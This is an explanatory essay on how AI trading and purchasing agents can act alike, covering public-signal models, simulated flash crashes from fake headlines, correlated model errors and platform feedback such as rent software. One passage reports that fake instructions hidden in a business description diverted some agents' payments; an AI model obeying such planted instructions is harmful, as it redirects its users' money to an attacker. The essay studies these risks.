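Each agent sees one public signal, such as a news report, and one private signal. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a more reliable signal has a higher precision. If the public signal has precision a and the private signal has precision b, the agent gives the public signal a weight of

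a/(a + b(1 − r))

and gives the rest to its private signal. When r is 0, this is the usual statistical weight, a/(a + b). As r approaches 1, the agent ignores its private signal almost completely.

To derive the formula, let w be the weight that all the other agents give the public signal, and let s = a/(a + b) be its weight in a plain estimate of the truth. An agent expects the others' average action to be w times the public signal plus (1 − w) times its own estimate of the truth, because the others' private errors cancel out. Its best action therefore gives the public signal a weight of s(1 − rw) + rw. In equilibrium this weight equals w, and solving for w gives the formula.

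An agent that tries to match the others gives shared news more weight than its precision alone would justify. For example, a report predicts that storage will cost $20 a terabyte next month, while an agent's own quotes point to $30. If both are equally precise, the agent's estimate is $25. But the other agents have read the same report, so it expects their average estimate to be $22.50. It also expects them to expect an average of $21.25, and each further round of guessing gives a figure closer to $20. With r = 0.8, the agent acts as if the price will be $21.67.

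This makes errors in the news more harmful. If the report is $10 too low, the average action is off by $5 when r is 0 and by $8.33 when r is 0.8. An error in the news doesn't cancel out across many agents the way private errors do. Similarly, in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the language-model traders' errors became fully correlated when they all read the same misleading commentary.

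Morris and Shin warned that a mistaken disclosure could therefore do great damage. But in their model, more precise public information lowers welfare only when its precision, a, is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r)b, which is never more than an eighth of b, the precision of each agent's private information. Lars Svensson's reply, *Social Value of Public Information: Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*, disputes that their paper is an argument for secrecy. The condition concerns the average effect of news, though, and a particular false headline can still mislead everyone.

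### What happens to the weight on news when the price disappears

The model can be extended to two public signals, a price and a news report. This extension is an illustration and is not in Morris and Shin's paper. Each public signal's weight is its precision divided by the sum of both public precisions and b(1 − r). The table sets all precisions to 1, so every signal has a typical error of 1. The last column gives the typical error that the whole group shares after private errors cancel out.

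| Wish to match (r) | Public signals | Weight on news | Total weight on public signals | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Price and news | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | News only | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | Price and news | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | News only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Agents that care a lot about matching mostly move their attention from the price to the news, so their total reliance on public signals falls only from 0.91 to 0.83. Agents that care little about matching turn more to their private information, and their total reliance on public signals falls from 0.71 to 0.56.

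The shared error grows in both cases. If the news is the only public signal, every agent makes its full error, whereas a second public signal may have an error that offsets it.

In the illustration, the price is an outside signal with its own independent error. A real price would already reflect some of the news, and it would move as the agents acted. The calculation therefore leaves out the main benefit of removing the price, which is that agents can no longer set off feedback through it.

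### When parties to separate deals want to match

In Morris and Shin's model, agents want to match everyone, but a company that trades one-on-one may care only about its own partners. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (Murayama, 2025) gives two examples: a firm's best price depends on the prices of its suppliers and distributors, and a currency or bond dealer is more willing to buy if the dealers it knows will take some of what it buys.

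If every agent gives the same total importance, d, to matching its partners, Murayama's result reduces to Morris and Shin's formula with d in place of r. An agent with four partners therefore relies on the news as much as an agent with 400, so having few partners does not by itself make an agent less sensitive to news.

Indirect ties can make an agent more sensitive to shared news. In one of Murayama's examples, Bob and Carol want to match each other, and Ann wants to match Bob. If the shared news is as precise as each agent's private signal, and Bob and Carol give matching a weight of 0.8 while Ann gives it 0.4, then Bob gives the news a weight of 0.83 and Ann gives it 0.67. If Bob did not care about matching anyone, Ann's weight on the news would be 0.60. Bob's wish to match Carol therefore makes Ann rely more on the news, even though Ann has no dealings with Carol.

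Publishing the news can even make Ann worse off, but only if private information accounts for more than about 81% of the total precision. Bob and Carol then follow the news to stay aligned with each other, and Ann has to choose between following Bob's errors and being misaligned.

Purchasing agents have a reason to match in several common situations:

- They need the same payment method or data format as their partners.
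- They buy goods to resell and depend on other dealers' willingness to buy.
- Their supplier needs enough customers to stay in business, so staying is riskier if others leave.

An agent haggling over a single delivery of office chairs has little reason to care what others pay. Some agents would rather differ from the crowd, for example when each supplier has limited capacity and the popular ones will fill up. Morris and Shin show that such agents rely more on their private information and less on the news. If their wish to differ has a strength of 0.8, on the same scale as the wish to match, they put 36% of their weight on the news and the rest on their private information. Agents that don't care what others do put 50% on the news.

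Agents may also react strongly to news without any wish to match, simply because they believe it.

### The false tweet of April 2013

At 1:07:50 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Barack Obama. The S&P 500 index lost $136.5 billion within three minutes, and the Dow Jones index fell by 143.5 points, or 0.98%, according to Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. The news agency announced the hack at 1:12, and by about 1:13 shares, bonds and oil were back near their earlier prices (Associated Press, 2013).

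It is unclear how much of the fall came from feedback. In KQED's *How a Phony Tweet Moved the Markets*, the security specialist Shane Shook blamed programs that scan the news for alarming combinations of words and sell automatically. If he is right, the programs were mainly reacting to the same tweet rather than to each other's sales.

Eric Hunsader of the data firm Nanex gave Fortune (2013) a different explanation. He thought that people had sold first and that programs had then followed the falling market, which would be feedback through the price. The first high-frequency traders reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most algorithms respond within milliseconds.

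### Three models and a fake headline

A simulation can help tell the two explanations apart because researchers can measure what each agent responds to. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena tested how three language models trade, then put hundreds of agents with those habits into a simulated market.

Each model received 108 market descriptions three times each. In each one, the model held 300 shares and could see the last five minutes of prices. Half the descriptions included an unsourced headline that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

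| Model | Sold after the headline | Response to price changes alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77% of cases | Never traded |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | Often sold after large falls if it was already losing money |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | Often bought after falls, but sometimes sold if it was losing money |

When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all their shares. The wording of the headline made little difference. Luna and DeepSeek also usually sold after reports of a chief executive's resignation or a lower profit forecast.

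The researchers also tested the models on real hoaxes. All three models always sold after the fake press release from 2000 that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold after the fake 2013 tweet about the White House, which was edited to say "the President" instead of Barack Obama's name. Luna almost always held its shares after this tweet and after a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, usually explaining that the news needed confirmation.

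With Obama's name restored, Gemini sold in 28% of cases instead of 96%, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. It had apparently recalled the event rather than evaluated the claim, which would not protect it from a new hoax.

The simulated market trades one stock, with a true value of $100 a share, for an hour. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. Each AI agent holds 300 shares and decides every four minutes, though not at the same second as the others. The researchers ran most settings 50 times and counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

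Without AI agents, the fake headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With agents that followed DeepSeek's answers, it caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run had a flash crash, whichever model the agents followed. With 400, the price fell by about 9.6% on average.

Luna provides the clearest evidence. Its agents ignored price changes, so they could not have been reacting to one another's sales, and they would have sold even if the price had been hidden. They could not have been copying one another either, because the model gave them no information about what other agents were doing. A common cause synchronised their sales, and the market still crashed.

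One form of amplification remained, because the simulated market lost depth when prices grew more volatile, as the real market did in 2010. When the researchers removed this feature from a version that used DeepSeek's answers, the headline no longer crashed the market with 200 agents, but it still did in every run with 400.

Much of the fall in price came from how quickly the agents sold. In a separate test without AI agents, a program sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. Value traders bought 80 shares a second for each dollar the price was below $100, so buying would match selling at about $97.50, close to the 2.6% fall in the simulation. Four hundred agents together held the same number of shares, but they sold within about four minutes and pushed the price down almost four times as far.

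Spreading the sales out helps less as the number of agents grows. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents but in 97% with 600. A headline that reached only half the agents caused no crashes with 200 agents but crashed the market in every run with 400.

Mixing the three models did not prevent headline crashes, which occurred in 92% of runs with 200 agents and all runs with 400. Dividing five investor personalities among 200 DeepSeek agents cut the rate to 4%, because agents with some of the personalities kept their shares. With 400 agents, every run still crashed.

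### When falling prices cause the selling

The same experiment also produced feedback when a large outside sale replaced the headline. The sale pushed the price down by 9.2%, about as far as in 2010. Luna's agents did nothing, and the fall stayed at 9.2%. DeepSeek's agents sold as their losses grew, which pushed the price down further and made other agents sell.

| DeepSeek agents | Average deepest fall | Share of the fall due to the agents |
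|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | None |
| 200 | 13.8% | 33% |
| 400 | 17.3% | 47% |
| 800 | 23.7% | 61% |

With 400 Gemini agents, the price fell 10.8%, because they bought some of the shares on the way down. A smaller sale of 120,000 shares lowered the price by only 2.6% on its own, but it led to a flash crash in 94% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall grew from 9.2% to 35.9%.

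Hiding the price from DeepSeek's agents would have stopped this amplification, because the price was their only link to one another, but the agents would still have sold in response to the headline. The two failures therefore need different remedies, as the researchers found when they tested several safeguards with 400 agents.

| Safeguard | Fall after headline (Luna) | Fall after headline (DeepSeek) | Fall after large outside sale (DeepSeek) |
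|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| A second source must confirm the news | 0.1% | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Agents stop trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Orders freeze for ten minutes after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 1.1% | 9.2% |

Checking sources removed the effect of the headline but did not stop agents from selling in response to prices. The check also has to work for nearly all agents. When it failed for half of 400 agents, as might happen if one news outlet copied another, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs. Several of the real hoaxes came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts or a press-release service, so checking only the source's name would probably not have caught them.

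True news can also cause excessive selling. When the company's value fell by 8%, 400 agents without safeguards pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value.

Safeguards that stopped agents from trading after a loss worked well. But under a stop-loss rule that made agents sell at a 3% loss, the price more than halved in 400 of 450 runs because each round of sales triggered the next.

US exchanges keep a large stock's price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes and pause trading if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. This pause never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents sold over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. The pause did start after the large outside sale, and with 400 DeepSeek agents it reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%.

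The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends on the depth of the simulated market, and markets two to ten times deeper took correspondingly more. The agents were also simple, each following a table of its model's earlier answers. But when Luna made live decisions in ten runs with 200 agents, nine runs crashed, the same number as with the table.

### Measuring harm without a common price

The headline experiment shows that agents can sell at the same time without feedback. But it measures the damage by the fall in a shared price, which agents in bilateral deals don't have. Their equivalent of a crash might be many customers cancelling contracts with the same supplier on the same day.

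A hypothetical storage provider has 1,000 customers who each pay $1,000 a month, and its fixed costs are $700,000 a month. A false report claims that it has lost customers' files, and a correction appears after four minutes, about as long as the Associated Press took in 2013. If 77% of the customers' agents have cancelled by then, the same share as Luna's sales on the headline, monthly revenue falls from $1 million to $230,000. The provider goes from a profit of $300,000 a month to a loss of $470,000, even though no agent saw another cancel and no public price moved.

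In the simulated share market, the price recovered within minutes because value traders saw a bargain and bought. The storage provider would have to win customers back one at a time, and some may have signed with a rival. But if contracts require 30 days' notice instead of allowing instant cancellation, agents can withdraw their cancellations after the correction, and the provider loses little.

Even if feedback didn't cause the 770 customers to leave, it could begin afterward. They all need storage, and rival providers may raise their quotes as they fill up. The 230 that stayed now depend on a company that is losing money, which gives them a reason to leave too. Useful measures of the harm would include the share of customers a supplier loses in a day, how many of them go without service and what they pay for a replacement.

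Bank deposits are comparable because a deposit is a contract between a customer and a bank. Bloomberg's *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026) notes that Silicon Valley Bank lost a quarter of its deposits in one day in 2023, and warns that AI tools may soon move money automatically. The damage came from withdrawals, which exceeded $40 billion, and the bank closed the next day.

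That run probably combined news with feedback, since customers discussed it on social media as it happened. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, simulated it with GPT-4.1 mini agents as depositors. About 81% of uninsured depositors withdrew their money, compared with about 35% of insured ones. Uninsured depositors have a much stronger reason to withdraw when others do, because they may lose money if they are late. But the simulated depositors could see a measure of the bank's stress, the latest withdrawals and one another's posts, so the result does not show how many would have withdrawn because of the news alone.

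Researchers could find out by repeating such a simulation with the other customers' choices hidden. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) made a similar comparison for choices between items of differing appeal. The results were almost perfectly predictable when agents chose independently, but varied much more when they could see earlier choices. For all 13 models, under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted an item's later popularity better than the item's appeal did.

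When a supplier faces false news, comparing runs in which agents can see each other's choices with runs in which they can't would measure the feedback. A company could try the hidden-choice runs on its own agents before a real report appears, because those runs don't require knowing what other companies' agents would do.

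## Agents built on the same or similar base models

Agents can make the same mistake at the same time even if they read no news and can't observe one another. Suppose purchasing agents at a thousand companies each negotiate a storage contract that renews for another year unless the customer cancels 90 days in advance. All the agents run on the same base model, which tends to miss such clauses. Each agent signs in private, and most of the companies end up locked in for a second year. The base model is a common cause of these mistakes, because they would still happen if every trace of the other agents' deals were hidden.

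### Why a larger group may not cancel its errors

Errors cancel out in a large group only if they are unrelated. Suppose N agents each estimate a fair price for storage. Each agent's error has variance σ², and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

To find the variance of the group's average error, add N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divide by N². The result is

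(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first part shrinks as the group grows, but the second part stays the same.

The effective number of independent agents is how many fully independent agents would vary, on average, as much as this group does. The average of M independent agents has a variance of σ²/M. Setting that equal to the group's variance gives

M = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which can never exceed 1/ρ. The table assumes that each agent's estimate is typically off by $1 and that ρ is 0.48, a value derived from an experiment with AI traders.

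| Agents | Typical error of the average, unrelated errors | Typical error of the average, ρ = 0.48 | Effective number at ρ = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | $0.32 | $0.73 | 1.88 |
| 100 | $0.10 | $0.70 | 2.06 |
| 10,000 | $0.01 | $0.69 | 2.08 |

Ten agents vary about as much as two independent ones, and so do ten thousand.

The correlation can be below 1 even if every agent runs on the same model, because a model's answers vary randomly from one attempt to the next. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Once the researchers subtracted a model's average answer to a question, the remaining errors of its copies were essentially uncorrelated. Averaging the answers of many copies therefore removes the random variation but leaves the model's usual error on that question.

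### How alike different models are

Using different models would solve the problem if their mistakes were unrelated, but several studies have found that they are not.

The figure of 0.48 comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, by Jillian Ross, Eric So, Zoe De Simone, Charles Pozniak and Andrew Lo. Seven models each responded to 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained, since buying an underpriced share helps correct its price. They then compared the remaining parts between the two models in each of the 21 possible pairs.

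Pairs of more capable models were more alike, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. In a large mixed group, the remaining variance was about 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model, so a little under half of the variation did not cancel out. Some of this shared variation may have been reasonable, because two models that both respond sensibly to an analyst's view also count as correlated.

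*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger set of models, more than 350. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a set with more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models again had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Companies that each choose the best model available may therefore end up with agents that make the same mistakes.

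Later measurements also found substantial correlations. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested models from many providers on general knowledge, mathematics and science. Guneet Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models to judge how pairs of statements relate, for example whether one follows from the other. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured forecasting errors. The last column of the table is 1/ρ, the maximum number of independent agents that a group of equally correlated agents could be equivalent to, however large the group.

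| Source | Agents compared | Average correlation | Highest effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Seven models, trading | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Josef Chen | 15 models, mixed questions | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Josef Chen | 15 models, harder questions | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Guneet Kohli | Nine models, comparing statements | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 15 small models, rough estimates | 0.64–0.67 | 1.5–1.6 |
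| *Preference Optimization* | Copies of the same model, forecasting | 0.68 | 1.5 |

These studies define errors differently, so small differences between rows mean little. People make more varied mistakes than models, at least when comparing statements. Across three sets of questions, the nine models in Guneet Kohli's study were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, while the human judges were worth 4.0 to 5.8.

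The studies seem to disagree about whether models from the same provider are especially alike. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 to 7 percentage points. On the harder questions, Josef Chen found correlations of 0.40 within a provider's family of models and 0.38 between families. On the mixed questions, the correlations were 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. Ross and colleagues had only 21 pairs, few of them from the same provider, so they could easily have missed an effect of this size. Switching to another provider probably makes agents a little less alike, but much of the similarity remains.

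A buyer may also not know how closely two models are related. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Asking several models and following the majority doesn't reliably help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

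### Rejected by everyone

Shared errors can do harm in markets where nobody sees a common price. Kim and colleagues used real résumés to simulate hiring, with each employer interviewing the quarter of applicants ranked highest by a randomly chosen language model. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers' rankings had been unrelated.

Purchasing agents built on the same or similar base models might all turn down a small supplier for the same poor reason. Each buyer would see one ordinary rejection, and only the supplier would know that hundreds of buyers had rejected it.

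Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that this kind of harm doesn't require a faulty tool or an unusual event. They proved that a group can make worse decisions overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each member on its own. When employers judge applicants separately, the second may notice a good candidate whom the first missed, which can't happen if both use the same ranking.

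### Why average correlation can miss the worst cases

The effective number describes how much a group's average varies, but not how often all its agents fail at once. Suppose three agents each review the same four contracts and each misreads two.

| Contract | Misread in the first case by | Misread in the second case by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents A, B and C | Agents A and B |
| 2 | Agent A | Agents A and C |
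| 3 | Agent B | Agents B and C |
| 4 | Agent C | Nobody |

In both cases, any two agents misread exactly one contract in common, as chance would produce, so the correlation between every pair is zero. But all three agents misread contract 1 in the first case, while in the second they never all misread the same contract.

Josef Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard calculation based on the models' pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Because there were so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Still, a company that relied on the average correlation would have underestimated the risk that every model fails together.

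### Hard questions and shared blind spots

Some of the measured similarity may come from the questions rather than the models. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models' judgements were equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones, but it counted all agreement, including cases where the models agreed because they were right.

Studies that count only errors can overstate how similar models are, because models that all do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones will look alike even if they have nothing else in common. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for the difficulty of each question. Most of the unexplained similarity disappeared, and some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

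However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the affected questions look hard. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when the researchers analysed them alone, but their similarities became visible when other companies' models were added. The researchers could not tell whether the full set of models was independent or so similar that the method could not detect the similarity.

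Guneet Kohli measured each question's difficulty independently of the models, by how much 100 people had disagreed about it. On the main set, the nine models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, about 22 percentage points less than if they had voted independently. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% with a finer breakdown of difficulty. This suggests that models share blind spots that people don't have, though a question can be hard for models without dividing people.

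Why agents make the same mistake may not matter much for a market's stability. If a thousand agents misread the same clause, a thousand companies sign the same bad contract, whether the clause was confusing or the models shared a weakness. The cause matters more for prevention, because clearer wording can fix a confusing clause, but catching a mistake that all the models make may require a human reviewer.

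### When similar agents improve a market

Agents that act alike can also all be right. Ross and colleagues simulated trading in a single stock whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. They replaced random traders with agents that all ran on the same model and received a rough estimate of the true value. With each of the three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as the number of agents increased.

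The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In a market with only AI traders, the average pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trades moved the price in the right direction, whereas every trade by all three models had done so when the comments were neutral.

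This mainly tested shared information. Each market used a single model, but agents on different models would also have read the misleading comments. In their theoretical analysis, Ross and colleagues separate errors caused by a model family from errors caused by conditions all agents share. Mixing families makes the family errors less correlated but doesn't affect the errors from shared conditions. That fits the fake-headline experiment, where mixing three models did not prevent crashes.

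The agents' starting positions were also a common cause, because they all began with similar amounts of cash and shares and so ran out of one or the other at about the same time. Similarly, purchasing agents with the same monthly budget could all stop buying in the last week of the month.

### Shared opinions and shared rules

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Saurabh Kohli, 2026) simulates AI investment advice using agents that manage clients' portfolios of 20 large US shares. The simulation separates the agents' shared opinions from their automatic reactions to prices. Each agent's opinion of a share has one part common to all models, one specific to its provider and one specific to the client.

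The simulation uses the 0.48 from Ross and colleagues and assumes that 40% of the variation in opinions is specific to the client. The average correlation between two agents' opinions is then

0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52H),

where H is the chance that two randomly chosen agents have the same provider. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66. The correlation is therefore about 0.49, so the opinions of any large number of agents amount to those of about two independent investors. Even with countless small providers, the number would rise only to 3.5.

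One might expect such a market to be prone to mass selling, and that having more providers would help. Saurabh Kohli tested this by measuring how far the agents' trading pushed the whole market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. If the agents managed 5% of the market, the fall was about 1.4%. The table shows how different changes affected the size of this fall.

| Change | Effect on the worst market-wide selling |
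|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% (no clear effect) |
| Client-specific share of opinions raised from 40% to 80% | +6% |
| Each trade spread over five days | −24% |
| Cap on agents' daily trading when it is unusually heavy | −35% |
| Different rule settings for different agents | −52% |
| Spread trades, trading cap and different settings together | −63% |

Adding providers did not help because an agent that likes one share usually sells another to pay for it. Agents with shared opinions therefore move money between shares but take little out of the market. The market-wide selling came mostly from automatic rules. Half of the agents had a rule to reduce their holdings when prices became more volatile, and 30% had a rule to halve them after a loss of more than 15%. Clients also consulted their agents more often after large price moves, which led to more trading.

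These results support the view that a shared price matters. The rules use market prices to detect a rise in volatility or a 15% portfolio loss. Without those prices, agents with the same opinions would still have crowded into the same shares, but would have had much less reason to sell everything at once. Saurabh Kohli also derives a loop gain for the rules. Shared opinions affect the size of the initial shock, and the rules affect how far it spreads.

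The simulation gives weaker evidence that feedback caused the selling. A rule that sells when volatility rises reacts the same way whether other agents or outside events moved the price. Saurabh Kohli concludes that outside events mostly triggered the volatility rules, which all the agents applied through the same risk model. The estimated loop gain was only 0.06, which would make an initial fall about 6% larger, even when every agent used automatic rules, agents managed 20% of the market, and large trades had an unusually strong effect on prices. The price seems to have acted mainly as a common signal about outside events and only slightly as part of a feedback loop.

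This is one simulation by one author, and its agents follow fixed rules instead of running on language models. It also leaves out investors who might buy when they see the agents selling.

Its main result may not carry over to purchasing, where a shift between suppliers can itself do harm. If every agent leaves one storage provider for another, the first may go bankrupt even though total demand for storage stays the same. Having many providers of AI models could matter more in that case, particularly if one of them fails. When Saurabh Kohli planted a false pessimistic belief in a model used by 80% of agents, the market fell by about 1.05%. When the model was one of ten equally popular ones, the market fell by 0.19%. When the same belief reached every model, the market fell by more than 1.2%, regardless of how many providers there were.

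### Habits that agents bring to private deals

In bilateral deals, similar agents may choose the same partner or accept the same kind of terms. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents look for restaurants and building contractors. The agents search a list, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay.

Every model tested accepted the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4.1, the least biased, chose the first contractor offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13%. The researchers concluded that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

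An agent that takes the first of several equally good offers loses nothing, but many agents that do this can crowd onto one supplier. Suppose 1,000 agents ask the same three storage providers for quotes, and one provider's software always answers first. If 80% of the agents accept the first offer, that provider gets 800 customers. If all the agents chose at random, it would get about 333, and almost never more than 380.

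Other weaknesses varied more between models. When three identical businesses appeared in search results, the leading models chose each about equally often, but the small model Qwen3-4B chose the third in 57% of restaurant searches and 67% of contractor searches. With some models, fake instructions hidden in a business's description often diverted all payments to that business, but they had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A mix of models would therefore have limited the damage from fake instructions, but would have done much less to reduce the preference for first offers.

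More recent research suggests that such habits persist. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measured how much more a seller could charge an AI shopper by adding marketing cues to a product's description. Different models responded to the cues in partly the same way, and the agents again strongly favored the first option. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that when agents haggled, the average price was lower if the buyer made the first offer than if the seller did.

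How agents divide the gains from a deal depends much more on the model. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, copies of the same model bargained with each other as buyer and seller. Buyers got an average of 40% of the joint gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The weakest model from each company accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found large differences between models in consumer deals, and some agents overspent or agreed to unreasonable terms.

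The evidence on whether instructions can make agents less alike is mixed. In Anthropic's employee marketplace, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices, but agents using a stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by contrast, the patience assigned to each side explained 90% of the variation in how agents split the gains. However, patience there was a number that both agents knew, which is more specific than an instruction to bargain aggressively. If many companies leave such a setting at its default, their agents could bargain alike even on different models.

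An update to one model can also suddenly change all the agents that use it, even if other agents run on different models. Suppose 10,000 purchasing agents run on the same model, and each gets 40% of the $1,000 joint gain from a contract with a supplier. If an update raises that share to 50%, suppliers lose a total of $1 million in the next round of contracts. This can happen without any agent seeing another's deal.

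### When acting alike turns into feedback

The markets that Bansal and colleagues simulated were static, so neither the agents nor the businesses learned from earlier deals. The agents' preference for first offers could make them act alike, but it couldn't produce feedback, because feedback requires the agents' deals to affect their later decisions, for example through a late delivery or a higher quote.

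A shortage can create feedback among agents even without a shared public price, as when shops inflate their orders to get more of a rationed product. Suppose 1,000 similar agents all choose the same storage provider because it answers first. Each needs 100 terabytes a week, but the provider has only 80,000 in total. It fills 80% of each order, so each agent gets 80 terabytes.

So far, the agents have only acted alike. Now suppose each one expects to get 80% of what it orders, so it orders 125 terabytes to receive 100. Total orders rise to 125,000 terabytes, and the provider can fill only 64% of each order. Every agent still gets 80 terabytes, so it orders even more the next week.

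The table compares this with a market where only half the agents inflate their orders and the rest keep asking for 100 terabytes.

| Week | Order per agent, all inflate | Share of order filled | Order per inflating agent, half inflate | Share of order filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80% | 100 | 80% |
| 2 | 125 | 64% | 125 | 71% |
| 3 | 156 | 51% | 141 | 66% |
| 4 | 195 | 41% | 150 | 64% |
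| Eventually | No limit | Approaches 0% | 167 | 60% |

If p is the share of agents that inflate their orders, the loop gain is

G = p × total need/total supply.

When all agents inflate their orders, the gain is 1 × 100,000/80,000 = 1.25, and orders grow without limit. When half do, the gain is 0.625, and orders settle down. In that case, the agents that inflate eventually get the full 100 terabytes while the others get only 60, which gives the others a reason to start inflating too. With this shortage, orders grow without limit once at least 80% of the agents inflate.

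The shared habit is a common cause of the agents' behaviour, and it also strengthens the feedback because more agents react in the same way. Using several models helps only if they don't all have this habit. The habit may be widespread, since the language models in the beer game also tended to overreact to unfilled orders.

If every agent instead bought its missing 20 terabytes elsewhere, orders at the first provider would stop growing. But if all 1,000 agents turned to whichever other provider answered first, that provider would suddenly need another 20,000 terabytes and might run short too.

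The first provider could also stop the loop by changing how it rations storage. If it based each customer's share on what that customer bought last year, an agent would gain nothing by ordering 125 terabytes instead of 100.

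## Platforms that link separate deals

A platform can link companies that never deal with one another, whereas a supplier that rations its stock links only its own customers. The platform links companies when many of them send it their data, consult its prices or run their agents on its computers. RealPage, a US company whose software recommends rents to landlords, linked competing landlords in this way even though each lease is a separate deal between landlord and tenant.

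### A loop made of leases

Anyone can see the rent that a landlord advertises, but the rent in a signed lease, after any discount, is usually private. So are the terms of renewals. The Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) includes the complaint in which the department and ten states accused RealPage and six landlords of breaking antitrust law. They allege that two of the company's programs worked like this:

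1. Every night, the software collected details of leases, discounts and applications from competing landlords.
2. It matched each type of apartment with similar ones nearby and worked out the range of rents that tenants there were actually paying.
3. It recommended a new rent each day. If rivals' rents had risen, it recommended an increase even when the landlord's own supply and demand were in balance.
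4. Landlords signed new leases, whose terms went into the data that night.

Rent-setting programs created reflexive feedback through private deals. One landlord's lease could affect the rent recommended to a rival within about a day, although neither landlord saw the other's lease. The programs set rents for about 3 million apartments but could draw on data from more than 16 million.

The complaint also describes a bias towards higher rents. The software could recommend rents above the top of the local range but never below the bottom. It could also accept its own recommendations automatically, with default limits of a 3% change a day or 8% a week. Landlords did not always follow the recommendations, but their final rents were usually close, within 1% in 40–50% of cases and within 5% in more than 85%.

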